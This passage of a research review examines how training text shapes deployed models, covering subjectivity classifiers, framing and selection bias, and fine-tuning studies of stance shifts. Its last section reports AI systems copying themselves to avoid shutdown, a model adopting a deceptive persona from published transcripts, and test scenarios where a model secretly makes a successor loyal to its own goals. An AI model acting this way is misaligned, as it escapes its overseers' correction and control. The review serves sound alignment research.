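| Romanian | No | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Polish | No | 0.57 | 0.69 | One annotator |
| Ukrainian | No | 0.63 | 0.64 | One annotator |
| Greek | No | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The best scores average 0.79 for the four languages with training data and 0.66 for the four without. In Ukrainian, the winning system beat the baseline by only about 0.01. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from the labels, since the organisers had less annotation for the unseen languages. But annotator agreement doesn't fully explain the scores, because Romanian had the lowest agreement and one of the highest scores. The Romanian sentences came from only four articles and the Greek set had just 48 subjective sentences, so a few unusual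 texts could have changed either score substantially. German annotators discussed every disputed sentence until they agreed, which may be one reason German had the highest score.

Scores also fell within a single language. Heil and Bang's submitted system scored 0.77 on the sentences they used to tune it and 0.68 on the test sentences. Both sets were English news, but about half of the tuning sentences were subjective, compared with under a third of the test sentences.

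The 2025 scores are the latest CheckThat! results for subjectivity, because the lab has since dropped that task. The 2026 tasks are to find the scientific paper behind a social media claim, to check numerical claims and to write fact-checking articles (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*).

### Prompted large models against small fine-tuned ones

Macro-F1 does not show how many value-laden items a screen would miss. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall for a range of methods on English sentences. False-positive rates can be estimated from these figures, assuming the paper used the set of 484 English sentences, 362 of them objective. The class proportions in that set reproduce the paper's macro-F1 scores.

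| Method | Recall on subjective sentences | False-positive rate (calculated) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned encoder | 39% | 4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one-line prompt | 67% | 48% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed rules | 56% | 22% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed rules and six examples | 60% | 9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, debate | 72% | 15% | 0.77 |
| Vote among five models | 59% | 6% | 0.79 |

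With only a one-line prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost half of the objective sentences as subjective. Written rules and six labelled examples removed most of those false alarms. Another method was a debate, in which one copy of the model argued that the sentence was subjective, another argued that it was objective, and a third decided. Variants of the debate reached 74 per cent recall on subjective sentences, the highest in any of the English experiments. A vote among five models had the best macro-F1 but missed 41 per cent of the subjective sentences. A developer who chose a screen by macro-F1 would pick the vote, although the debate lets fewer subjective sentences through. The debate also needs three model calls per sentence, which is a lot of computation when a screen has to read everything that a deployed model might learn from.

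In the official ranking, fine-tuned encoders took first place in German and English, and a prompted model won in Italian. It scored 0.8104, just ahead of the CEA-LIST entry, which combined prompted models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The best Italian entry that used only fine-tuned encoders scored 0.7750.

The CEA-LIST entry also won in Arabic, by almost 0.10. Elbouanani and colleagues attribute this partly to poor labels. A fine-tuned model learns the errors in its training labels, while a prompted model is exposed to only a few of them. They cite an Arabic sentence labelled objective that urged other fronts to unite with the people of Jenin against "the enemy", and an announcement of a World Cup broadcast labelled subjective. When one of them, a native speaker, relabelled a small sample, the score rose moderately, to 0.65.

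The prompted models in these entries were mostly small versions from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable and might well catch more. But a higher score would only mean closer agreement with the labels, and agreement among trained annotators on those labels was 0.30 to 0.55.

### Three prompts, one sentence

Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, compared three ways of prompting a model and showed how each handled the sentence "Blanco established himself earlier in his career working for Dr. Luke's Kasz Money Productions."

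With the Annotation prompt, o3-mini gets 14 rules and must return a label and an explanation in one step. It labelled the sentence objective because the sentence states a fact about a career and contains no opinion from the author.

The DoubleDown method uses GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite a sentence in a subjective style and an objective style, then to choose which version better preserves the original meaning. For a sentence about Blanco, the subjective version said he made a name for himself at "a crucial turning point", while the objective version said only that he had worked for the company earlier in his career. The model chose the objective version and labelled the sentence objective, even though that version had dropped the sentence's only judgement, the claim that Blanco established himself. The method can therefore label a text objective when removing its judgement changes little else.

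In the Perspective method, the model makes a case for each side and then chooses between them. Here GPT-4.1-mini labelled the sentence subjective, on the grounds that "established himself" implies success and people differ over what counts as success. This reading is defensible, but a screen that applied it consistently would flag a large share of ordinary biographies.

The Annotation prompt was the most robust of the three in the team's development tests. The team won the Italian task with it and, using the same method, scored 0.7228 in English, in the middle of the field. Sahitaj and colleagues think the prompt works well where the text closely follows the cues described in the rules. If so, most of the work in building a prompted screen would go into the rules, and rules written for news would need rewriting for conversations or manuals.

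### What the labels miss

A system that matched every CheckThat! label would still be a poor screen for values, because the labels record whether an article's author is giving an opinion, which is what a fact-checker needs to know. In Fasulo and colleagues' summary of the guidelines, subjective sentences include personal opinions, sarcasm, calls to action, discriminatory language and figures of speech that convey an opinion. Objective sentences include factual statements, factual conclusions, open-ended comments and the reported opinions of third parties.

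The rule that reported opinions count as objective affects the most material. One Ukrainian test sentence, in which Donald Trump says that Europe has a big problem with immigration, is labelled objective. This makes sense for a fact-checker, since the journalist only reports what Trump said. Elbouanani and colleagues put the rule into their prompt twice, the second time in capitals, which would probably correct GPT-5's tendency to score quotations as opinion. A values screen would do better to keep that tendency. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Another Ukrainian sentence, which reports that a vice-chancellor considers European regulation inadequate, is labelled subjective.

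Teams also differ on how to label predictions. Heil and Bang give "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month" as a representative objective sentence. Its tone is calm and impersonal, but it depends on a forecast, and the passive wording hides whose. Predictions count as subjective under the rules in the CEA-LIST prompt, so these two teams from the same competition would label the sentence differently. Most respondents in the Pew survey also classed a prediction as an opinion.

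CheckThat! can also label a report of feelings as objective. One Bulgarian sentence, in which the writer describes feeling stupid after learning the facts, has that label because it recounts an experience. Training on many such accounts could affect a model's persona, and screening with these labels would miss that risk.

Changing only the style of a sentence can also change its label. One of Heil and Bang's subjective examples is "Gone are the days when they led the world in recession-busting." To get more training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite it in an objective style. They labeled the new version objective, though it still describes the end of an era in which these people were "at the forefront of overcoming economic downturns." In both versions, a once-leading country or group has declined, and a reader who accepts either will think less of its present economic management.

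Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences that annotators had disagreed on. Some were sarcastic, such as "What could possibly go wrong?", which contains no opinion words. Others used phrases that sound neutral but are associated with one side of a dispute, including several about race and immigration. The team attributes such disagreements partly to the annotators' social and political backgrounds, and stresses that isolated sentences were often hard to judge without the surrounding text.

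### Stance, framing and genre

There is less evidence on the other detectors. Song and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 classified political stance about as well as humans but still struggled with sarcasm. The stance result is encouraging for a screen with a short list of sensitive topics, because a developer could ask the classifier about each topic in turn.

Milner and colleagues' tool gives a view of what fact-checkers can use in practice. It is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. Its subjectivity classifier, which its developers trained on data from the 2023 CheckThat! round, reached an F1 of 0.78 in English. The tool's classifiers for more specific properties do much worse, as averages over nine languages show:

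- Framing, which sorts articles by perspective into nine categories such as "Fairness, Equality and Rights": macro-F1 0.60.
- Genre, which separates objective reporting, opinion and satire: macro-F1 0.49.
- Persuasion techniques, of which there are 23: macro-F1 0.24.

Lower scores are expected when there are more categories to confuse, and three of the nine languages were absent from the training data. But the genre classifier, whose task is closest to screening a whole document, has only three categories.

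The framing classifier also illustrates a limit of any detector that works from a list of values. It can identify articles that treat a subject as a matter of fairness and rights, but those articles may argue for either side or only report a court case. Rejecting them all would discard most legal news, and accepting them all would leave their stances unchecked.

### From news sentences to update candidates

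All of the CheckThat! data are single sentences from news, and the English test sentences average about 29 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Update candidates are often longer. Milner and colleagues score each sentence of a whole article and show an overall percentage, which falls into one of three bands from objective to highly subjective. A journalist can look at the highlighted sentences, but an automatic screen has to turn the sentence scores into one decision, and both obvious ways of doing so have problems.

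If the screen uses the percentage of flagged sentences, a 50-sentence report with one sentence urging staff to distrust a group of patients scores 2 per cent and passes. If it rejects any document with a flagged sentence, the risk of a false alarm grows with the document's length. The five-model vote in Elbouanani and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of objective sentences. If its errors on different sentences were independent, a purely factual 50-sentence document would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). Screening sentence by sentence avoids this choice, but the classifier then lacks context, a problem that Sahitaj and colleagues describe.

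CheckThat! labels are hard to apply to conversations because they concern only the views of an article's author, and every line in a chat log is somebody's quoted speech. If the rule on reported speech were applied literally, the whole log would be objective, including a user's angry complaint. If each message is treated as a separate text, the complaint becomes subjective, but so might a bug report such as "I think the export button stopped working after the update", because the CEA-LIST rules treat expressions of uncertainty as signs of subjectivity. Users often write like this, and the developer may want the model to learn from these tentative messages.

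Code and task records differ even more from the classifiers' training data. In a log of 300 support cases, an agent might refuse a refund to every customer who wrote in broken English. Each entry would correctly state what the agent did, so a subjectivity classifier would have nothing to flag. A large model that read the whole log might notice the pattern, but the CheckThat! scores don't measure how often it would.

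The available measurements all concern smaller changes than these, and even those changes lowered accuracy considerably. Heil and Bang's system scored 0.09 lower on new articles in the same language. Fasulo and colleagues trained one classifier on Arabic, Bulgarian and German, and it scored 0.74 on English and Italian. When they trained on English and Italian instead, the score on the other three languages was 0.61. A change in labelling practice can matter more than new articles or new languages. Elbouanani and colleagues' prompts with six examples scored 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic sentences, but their Arabic scores on the 2025 data stayed below 0.55, and machine translation into English did not raise them above 0.6. For conversations or task records, a developer would have to label a sample of that material and measure recall on it.

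The threshold may not transfer to new material either. Fasulo and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of sentences. This raised the F1 for subjective sentences from 0.42 to 0.56 in Arabic but made almost no difference in German. A threshold that suits a news corpus, where a third of the sentences may be subjective, could be badly wrong for deployment material that is nearly all factual.

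Classifiers can also favour one side. Adding tone scores to Fasulo and colleagues' system raised its F1 on subjective English sentences from 0.48 to 0.53. Across the data, the subjective sentences it newly caught were markedly negative in tone, while those it newly missed were much less so. Negative tone was associated with the subjective label in English news, but in Arabic the pattern was weaker or even reversed. A screen built this way would be more likely to block criticism than praise. Over many updates, a model could then be trained on more text defending a policy than criticising it, without the developer having chosen a side.

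The risk is harder to see in prompted models, because their standard for neutral wording comes from their own training. A model may label a phrase as factual when it matches the views the model learned, and flag the opposing side's equivalent as value-laden. Sahitaj and colleagues warn of a similar effect from unbalanced labels, which could lead a classifier to over-predict subjectivity for some languages or cultures. A developer could test for this bias with mirrored pairs of sentences that differ only in the side they favour, such as "The tax rise protects families" and "The tax cut protects families". If the screen consistently flags one side more often, the developer can revise the instructions or add models from other developers to the vote, though models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

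## Can true, neutrally worded text still carry a stance?

Yes, a writer can favour one side without opinionated words or false statements, through framing or selection. Framing presents the same facts in wording or an order that favours one reading. Selection means choosing which true facts to include. A classifier can catch framing if the wording shows signs of opinion, but selection may leave no sign in any single item, because the evidence is in what the writer omitted.

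Researchers do not always separate framing from selection. *NeuS* (2022), a project on neutral news summaries, treats both as framing bias, calling the first lexical and the second informational. The difference matters for a screen because an editor can often remove framing by rewording a sentence, but correcting selection requires information from outside the text.

### The same facts in different words

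*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the classic demonstration of framing. Students at two universities were told that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and were asked to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described by deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first programme.

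Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Neither contains a recommendation or an opinion word, so a subjectivity classifier should pass both. An editor who replaced each number of people who "will be saved" with the matching number who "will die" would change many readers' choices without changing any facts.

Wording also changes the judgements that language models give. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) labelled 63,926 Chinese news headlines by strength of framing and gave models matched versions of the same headline. The framing shifted how misleading and how severe the models judged the news to be, in four independently developed model families. A screen that prompts a language model to judge update candidates could therefore score two equivalent candidates differently.

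### Training a model on one kind of wording

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested how the wording of training text affects a model. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages on 100 topics involving animals, including slaughter audits, pets and laboratory research. The passages in each pair share a topic and are meant to differ in only one of ten features, with 100 pairs for each feature. In a pair that tests moral vocabulary, one passage refers to a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and describes neglect as cruelty. The other refers to a "protocol" for freeing them and gives the increased risk of obstruction and contamination as the reason.

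For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 passages without it. They did this with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which have about one billion and seven billion weights, and repeated every run with five random seeds, producing 200 fine-tuned models. Both starting models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants.

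The test used 50 questions about the treatment of animals, each with two prepared answers. One answer reaches a pro-animal conclusion. The other acknowledges the concern for animals but reaches a different conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off. The two answers share almost all their vocabulary about animals, so a model can't favour one simply because training made such words more familiar. The preference score compares how probable each answer is according to the model:

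preference score = average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − average log-probability per token of the other answer

A positive score means the pro-animal answer is more probable. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored +0.774 and Mistral +0.594, and each model favoured the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. A score of 0.774 means a typical token in the pro-animal answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the alternative.

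The table shows the score after training on passages with each feature minus the score after training on passages without it. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Feature | Example with the feature | Example without it | Effect on Llama | Effect on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" | "preliminary" | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | "moral duty" | "protocol" | +0.174 | +0.073 |
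| Emotion words | "trembling" | "motionless" | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | "impressive" | a plain response time | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | a sequence of events | a list of conditions | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severity of harm | deep wounds | no signs of distress | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediacy | "right now" | "years ago" | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | "I" | "the crew member" | +0.003* | none* |
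| Sensory detail | the feel of cold steel | "accessed the ventilation panel" | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | "possibly" | "confirm" | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten effects had the same direction on both models, although the five largest on Llama were much weaker on Mistral. Moral vocabulary, emotion words and evaluative claims all strengthened Llama's preference, and a classifier for subjective wording should detect most such wording. This supports the basic idea of screening, because wording that a classifier can detect changes which answers a model favours.

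The same classifier would probably pass the passages that differ in narrative structure, severity of harm or immediacy. For example, a report that an animal is bleeding from deep cuts can be checked by an observer and needs no opinion words. Yet severity of harm had the largest effect on Mistral. Strictly speaking, this feature does not test framing, because one passage describes an injured animal and the other an unharmed one. The difference is closer to selection, as when one model trains only on reports of injuries and another on reports of healthy animals.

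A screen that rejects hedged text could also be counterproductive. The CEA-LIST rules count uncertainty as subjective, so a screen that followed them would tend to reject hedged passages and admit confident ones. In this experiment, the hedged passages weakened the pro-animal preference relative to the confident ones. The screen would therefore shift the mix of training material in one political direction without detecting any political content.

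### Neutral passages moved the models too

A screen can keep a model's values fixed only if training on the admitted material leaves them roughly unchanged. This training shifted Llama's values. The reported figures imply that its average score ended below its score before fine-tuning in 16 of the 20 training conditions.

For some features, training on neutral passages lowered Llama's score more than training on loaded ones. The score fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.485 after training on the matched passages without them. Confident passages lowered it to 0.688 and tentative ones to 0.496. A developer who wanted to preserve Llama's original preference would have done worse by rejecting the emotional passages and admitting the neutral ones than by not screening at all.

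The two models also responded differently to neutral text. After training on "protocol"-style passages, Llama ended about 0.06 below its baseline and Mistral about 0.09 above. These differences are small and may partly be noise, but they illustrate why an effect label for one model may be wrong for another.

Brazilek and Dunn suggest that fine-tuning on any 100 passages tends to narrow what Llama has learned and erode some of its existing preference. They did not train a comparison group on text unrelated to animals, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from neutral writing about animals and how much any small training set would have caused. If fine-tuning itself causes the loss, screening the text could not fully prevent it.

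The results also warrant caution because the models were small and had no assistant training, and the test measured the probability of prepared answers, not what a model would write to a user. The pro-animal answers used slightly more declarative sentences, while the alternatives used more concessive ones. Training on hedged passages could make concessive sentences more probable whatever their conclusion, which might explain part of the hedging and certainty effects.

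The results also appear to depend heavily on the particular passages. Two sets were tentative in style, one with hedging and one without certainty, but Llama scored 0.663 after training on one and 0.496 after the other, a gap almost as large as the biggest effect in the table. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation concerned with AI and animal welfare, and the paper ends with advice to advocates on how to write for models. Its data and analysis code are public, so others can check the findings.

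### How common selection is, and how hard it is to detect

Slant appears to come more often from the choice of facts than from wording, at least in political news. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) collected articles about 100 events, with one article on each event from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators marked 1,727 phrases and sentences that tended to affect a reader's feelings about the main people or groups in the story. Of these, 478 worked through wording and 1,249 through the information they gave. In one example, Fox reported that Democratic candidates calling for the release of an official report were also collecting supporters' email addresses, a detail that would be harmless in an article about how campaigns operate.

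Almost half of the slanted information was in quotations, which the CheckThat! rules label as objective. Neutrally worded information can also be slanted. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) cites a story about Mike Huckabee's decision to run for president, in which annotators marked a fact that reflected well on him as biased because of the surrounding story.

Automatic detection of slant has been poor. A fine-tuned encoder in Fan and colleagues' tests caught 43 per cent of the sentences with slanted information, and 44 per cent of the sentences it flagged were in fact slanted. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system that got an F1 near zero on a category for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which made up less than 7 per cent of the training examples. Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty will remain because detecting an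 omission requires facts that are not in the text.

A reader can occasionally infer an omission from the text itself. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes balanced and that 22 per cent thought they leaned left. These figures do not add up to 100 per cent because the newspaper left out the 19 per cent who thought ARD leaned conservative. For most selections of facts, readers have no total to check against.

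When Fan and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or a slanted addition, they checked the other two articles on the event. If another outlet had included the detail, they treated it as probably relevant. They therefore needed three articles to judge one sentence, and their judgment still depended on what the other two outlets had chosen to include.

### Factual edits to Wikipedia

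A facts-only screen should admit encyclopaedia edits most readily. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about fast-food chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles in *Small edits, large models*. The edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, but together they make animal welfare more prominent in those articles.

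To estimate the edits' influence, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. For each document, they then calculated how much worse the model would predict a set of questions if it had been trained without that document. In each of five runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all edits. For questions on other subjects about the same companies and politicians, such as how many stores a chain has, four to six of the top ten were edits, about what chance would produce.

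The most consistently influential edits contained concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027 or criticism of a restaurant group for slow progress on a similar promise. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

This seems to contradict *Assert, don't describe*, in which evaluative writing strengthened the model's preference and concrete description weakened it. But the two studies use "concrete" differently. *Assert, don't describe* tested sensory detail, such as the feel of cold steel, while the other study found that names, dates and commitments were influential. They also measured different outcomes. A company's dated commitment probably helps a model predict text about that company, whether or not it makes the model more sympathetic to hens.

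In an early experiment, Brazilek and Dunn measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. When they rewrote the pairs of passages so that both contained nearly the same words about animals, the differences almost vanished. The model had been learning vocabulary, and they could not use perplexity to distinguish that from learning a stance.

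The same objection applies to the Wikipedia results. After training on the edits, the model's perplexity on animal-welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, but training on the random passages improved its prediction of them by a similar proportion. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction quality, not what a chatbot would say. Their subtitle, which refers to shaping "LLM values", goes further than this evidence. They also argue that the edits have already affected the largest commercial models, but they measured influence in a training set where edits made up half the documents, a far greater share than in any commercial model's training. They disclose affiliations with animal welfare organisations.

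The study does support the more modest claim that factual edits can teach a model to associate a company with animal welfare. Such a model might mention the company's egg policy when a customer asks where to have lunch. Nobody has tested whether these edits have that effect. If they do, the model's answers would favour one concern over others, even if what it says about right and wrong didn't change.

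### Accurate answers that changed behaviour

There is more direct evidence that factually defensible text can change how a larger model behaves. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. One set contained 50 examples of sales advice about dietary supplements. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the studied range, but the answers emphasised claims that promoted a particular product. On prompts that express dangerous delusions, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59 after training.

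Selection was not the only possible cause, since the answers also used a confident marketing style and ended by encouraging the reader to buy. A classifier could easily catch those features. In another set, the researchers kept the content of accurate answers about food safety and changed only the tone, to that of a wellness magazine that contrasts pure food with contaminated food. After training on this set, the pushback score fell to 0.58, about the same decline as after the supplement marketing, though fine-tuning itself might have caused part of either decline.

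Their economics sets are harder for a screen to handle. The researchers answered the same 200 questions from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced positions, all in dry academic prose. Training on right-leaning answers moved most of the model's views to the right, including on subjects the training data did not cover, and left-leaning answers moved most of them to the left. Balanced answers also moved the model to the right. Balanced material can push a left-leaning model rightward, so a screen that admits nothing else does not necessarily keep a model's views stable.

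### Partisan text and truthful text

Earlier work had linked models' political leanings to their training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of news and Reddit posts. They wanted to know whether data that was not openly hateful could still shift the models, and they filtered out potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models. They then scored each model on two scales from −10 to 10, based on its responses to 62 political statements.

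The models generally moved towards the politics of their training text. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts produced the largest reported shift, moving RoBERTa's social values score from 2.97 to −3.03, where lower scores are more liberal. But most shifts were small, and longer training on more text did not push the models to the extremes. News, the more formal source, changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average, compared with 1.60 for Reddit. Partisan news contains plenty of opinion, some of which a subjectivity filter would have removed. The study therefore shows that text without obvious hate can shift a model, but it does not show that neutrally worded text can.

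Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence on factual text in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which supply the ratings in reinforcement learning, on four datasets of true and false statements. These covered everyday facts, school science, claims about entities on Wikipedia and questions that tend to elicit false answers. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Across the four datasets and three model sizes, the left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of 12 combinations.

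Political material in the datasets can't easily explain the result, because the researchers found very little and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a stylistic habit, such as more frequent negation. A simple model that learned only short word sequences showed a similar pattern on one dataset but not on the other three. The lean varied by topic, with the truth-trained models favouring left-leaning statements on labour unions and renewable energy but right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. Larger models usually leaned further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in *Large Means Left*, which compared language models' answers with the positions of German political parties.

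Fulay and colleagues did not identify the source of the lean. Their starting models may have absorbed it in pretraining, and training on truthfulness may then have brought it out. A later study makes this more plausible. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the Pile, the text collection used to train the same Pythia family of models, and classified 4.46 per cent of its documents as left-leaning and 1.75 per cent as right-leaning. If this explanation is right, a model's political preferences might become more visible even when a screen admits only true, apolitical statements, because those preferences were in the weights before screening began.

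Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions that three model families expressed on eight policy issues with the positions in the models' training data, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This fits the idea that models absorb the balance of views in their training text, but it does not establish cause. The training collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's positions would probably correlate with a collection it had never trained on.

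Both research groups found problems with using language models to judge political text, which a screen would have to do. Feng and colleagues' left-leaning models were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient towards left-leaning ones, and their right-leaning models did the reverse. Ceron and colleagues' classifier caught 59 per cent of left-leaning news articles and 75 per cent of right-leaning ones. If a screen used it on 100 articles of each kind, it would miss 41 left-leaning articles and 25 right-leaning ones, so most of the political articles that remained would be left-leaning.

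Ceron and colleagues also give an example of how a small change can make an informational text political. A description of a country's tax system may seem purely factual, but a slight change can shift its focus to the system's inefficiencies. Even if each inefficiency is real, focusing on them conveys a stance.

### Twenty true statements

Suppose a city starts charging people to drive into its centre, and there are 20 relevant true statements about the results. Ten are favourable, such as "Buses cross the centre four minutes faster", and ten are unfavourable, such as "Small shops pay more for deliveries". Over a month, a deployed model receives ten of the 20 as update candidates, and nine of those ten are favourable.

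Every statement is true and neutral, so an item-by-item screen admits all ten. The pattern becomes suspicious only when someone looks at the ten together and asks how often a random choice would produce it:

- There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 statements from 20.
- Only one of them contains all ten favourable statements.
- Another 100 contain nine favourable statements and one unfavourable one (10 × 10).

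Random choice would produce nine or more favourable statements in 101 of 184,756 cases, about 0.05 per cent of the time, so a check on the whole batch could flag such an imbalance.

The calculation depends on knowing that the pool was split 10–10. If 18 of the 20 true statements were favourable, random choice would produce nine or more favourable statements about 76 per cent of the time, and the same batch would be unremarkable. The screen receives identical text in both cases, so it would need a list of the relevant facts left out of the batch to tell the cases apart.

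Even with a complete list, the check would miss mild slants. In the evenly split pool, random choice yields seven or more favourable statements about 9 per cent of the time, so a source that always gave seven favourable facts and three unfavourable ones would look ordinary on any one subject. Comparing many subjects would reveal the slant, but someone would first have to decide which positions on parking, housing and schools belong to the same side. Checking 2,000 evenly split subjects for nine or more favourable statements would also raise about one false alarm by chance.

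Someone also has to define the pool of facts. A developer could list them for a few sensitive subjects, but choosing what to list is itself a selection. The count depends on how the author divides the facts. Faster buses, more punctual buses and fewer missed connections could be three favourable statements or one. Counting also gives a trivial benefit the same weight as a serious harm, and weighting them would require a judgement about how much each matters.

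A developer could instead compare sources, as Fan and colleagues' annotators did. This works best for events that several outlets cover, and it fails if they all omit the same fact. In the hospital example, it would help little with the one-sided treatment article if the hospital's documents were the only source on how its patients had fared. A model could also supply missing facts from what it already knows, but its knowledge has gaps too and often includes nothing about recent events, which are the main reason for updating the model.

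True statements about some subjects mostly favour one side, so an equal split is not always the right target. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text, and they doubt that real political neutrality is possible. They ask developers to document what their training data contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. For a deployed model, that could mean keeping a running count of admitted items by subject, source and direction. The count would not determine the right proportions, but a developer could use it to notice, for example, that nine in ten recent items about the traffic charge came from the city's press office.

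A data stream can be slanted without anyone intending it. Customers contact a support desk mostly when something has gone wrong, so its conversations about a product will be largely unfavourable even if most buyers are satisfied. A model that learned from those conversations could pick up an unfavourable stance toward the product even though the reports were accurate. The developer could check for this by comparing the conversations with sales and return figures, but such figures usually don't exist for a user's account of an employer or a neighbour.

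## Do factual reports about how AI systems behave change a model's behaviour?

Factual reports about how AI systems behave can change a model's behaviour, at least when they make up a noticeable share of its training text before release. There is much less evidence that they do so through small updates to a model already in use.

Suppose this sentence is being considered as training material for a deployed model: "During a safety test, an AI agent copied itself to another server after learning that its operator planned to shut it down." A facts-only screen would admit it because it is calm and checkable, recommends nothing and takes no side. But unlike a report about buses or drug doses, it describes an AI system, like the model that would train on it.

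When a base model continues a passage in which an AI assistant faces a choice, it predicts what the assistant would do based on what its training text contains about AI systems, including news, research papers and science fiction. If that text mostly depicts AI systems deceiving their operators, the model is more likely to continue the passage with deception. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the base model into an assistant, starts from a model with those expectations. Researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment when depictions of badly behaved AI produce badly behaved AI.

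Something similar seems to have happened to a commercial model. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own research papers. Anthropic thought the likely cause was training on transcripts it had published with the paper. It then trained the model on prompts from the paper, paired with answers based on the behaviour of an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. According to Willison's excerpts, this removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic also began adding machine-readable markers to its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from future training data. The transcripts accurately recorded an experiment, but they showed the deceptive behaviour at length, which a short news report would not.

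### Training models on good and bad examples of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly general web text. One model received the text unfiltered. For another, a blocklist removed most documents about AI. Two more received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One of these models received documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the other received documents in which they behaved well. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and stories, and they explained why the AI chose to behave badly rather than well, or the reverse.

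To measure misalignment, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that choose the unacceptable action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and the order of the options. The researchers based 2,671 scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents depicted similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and generated no documents for them, to test whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

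| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

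Choosing at random would give a rate of 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent means that it barely distinguished the two actions, not that it consistently preferred bad ones. Adding bad examples throughout training moved the rate to almost exactly 50 per cent on the article scenarios and had no effect on the textbook ones. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios.

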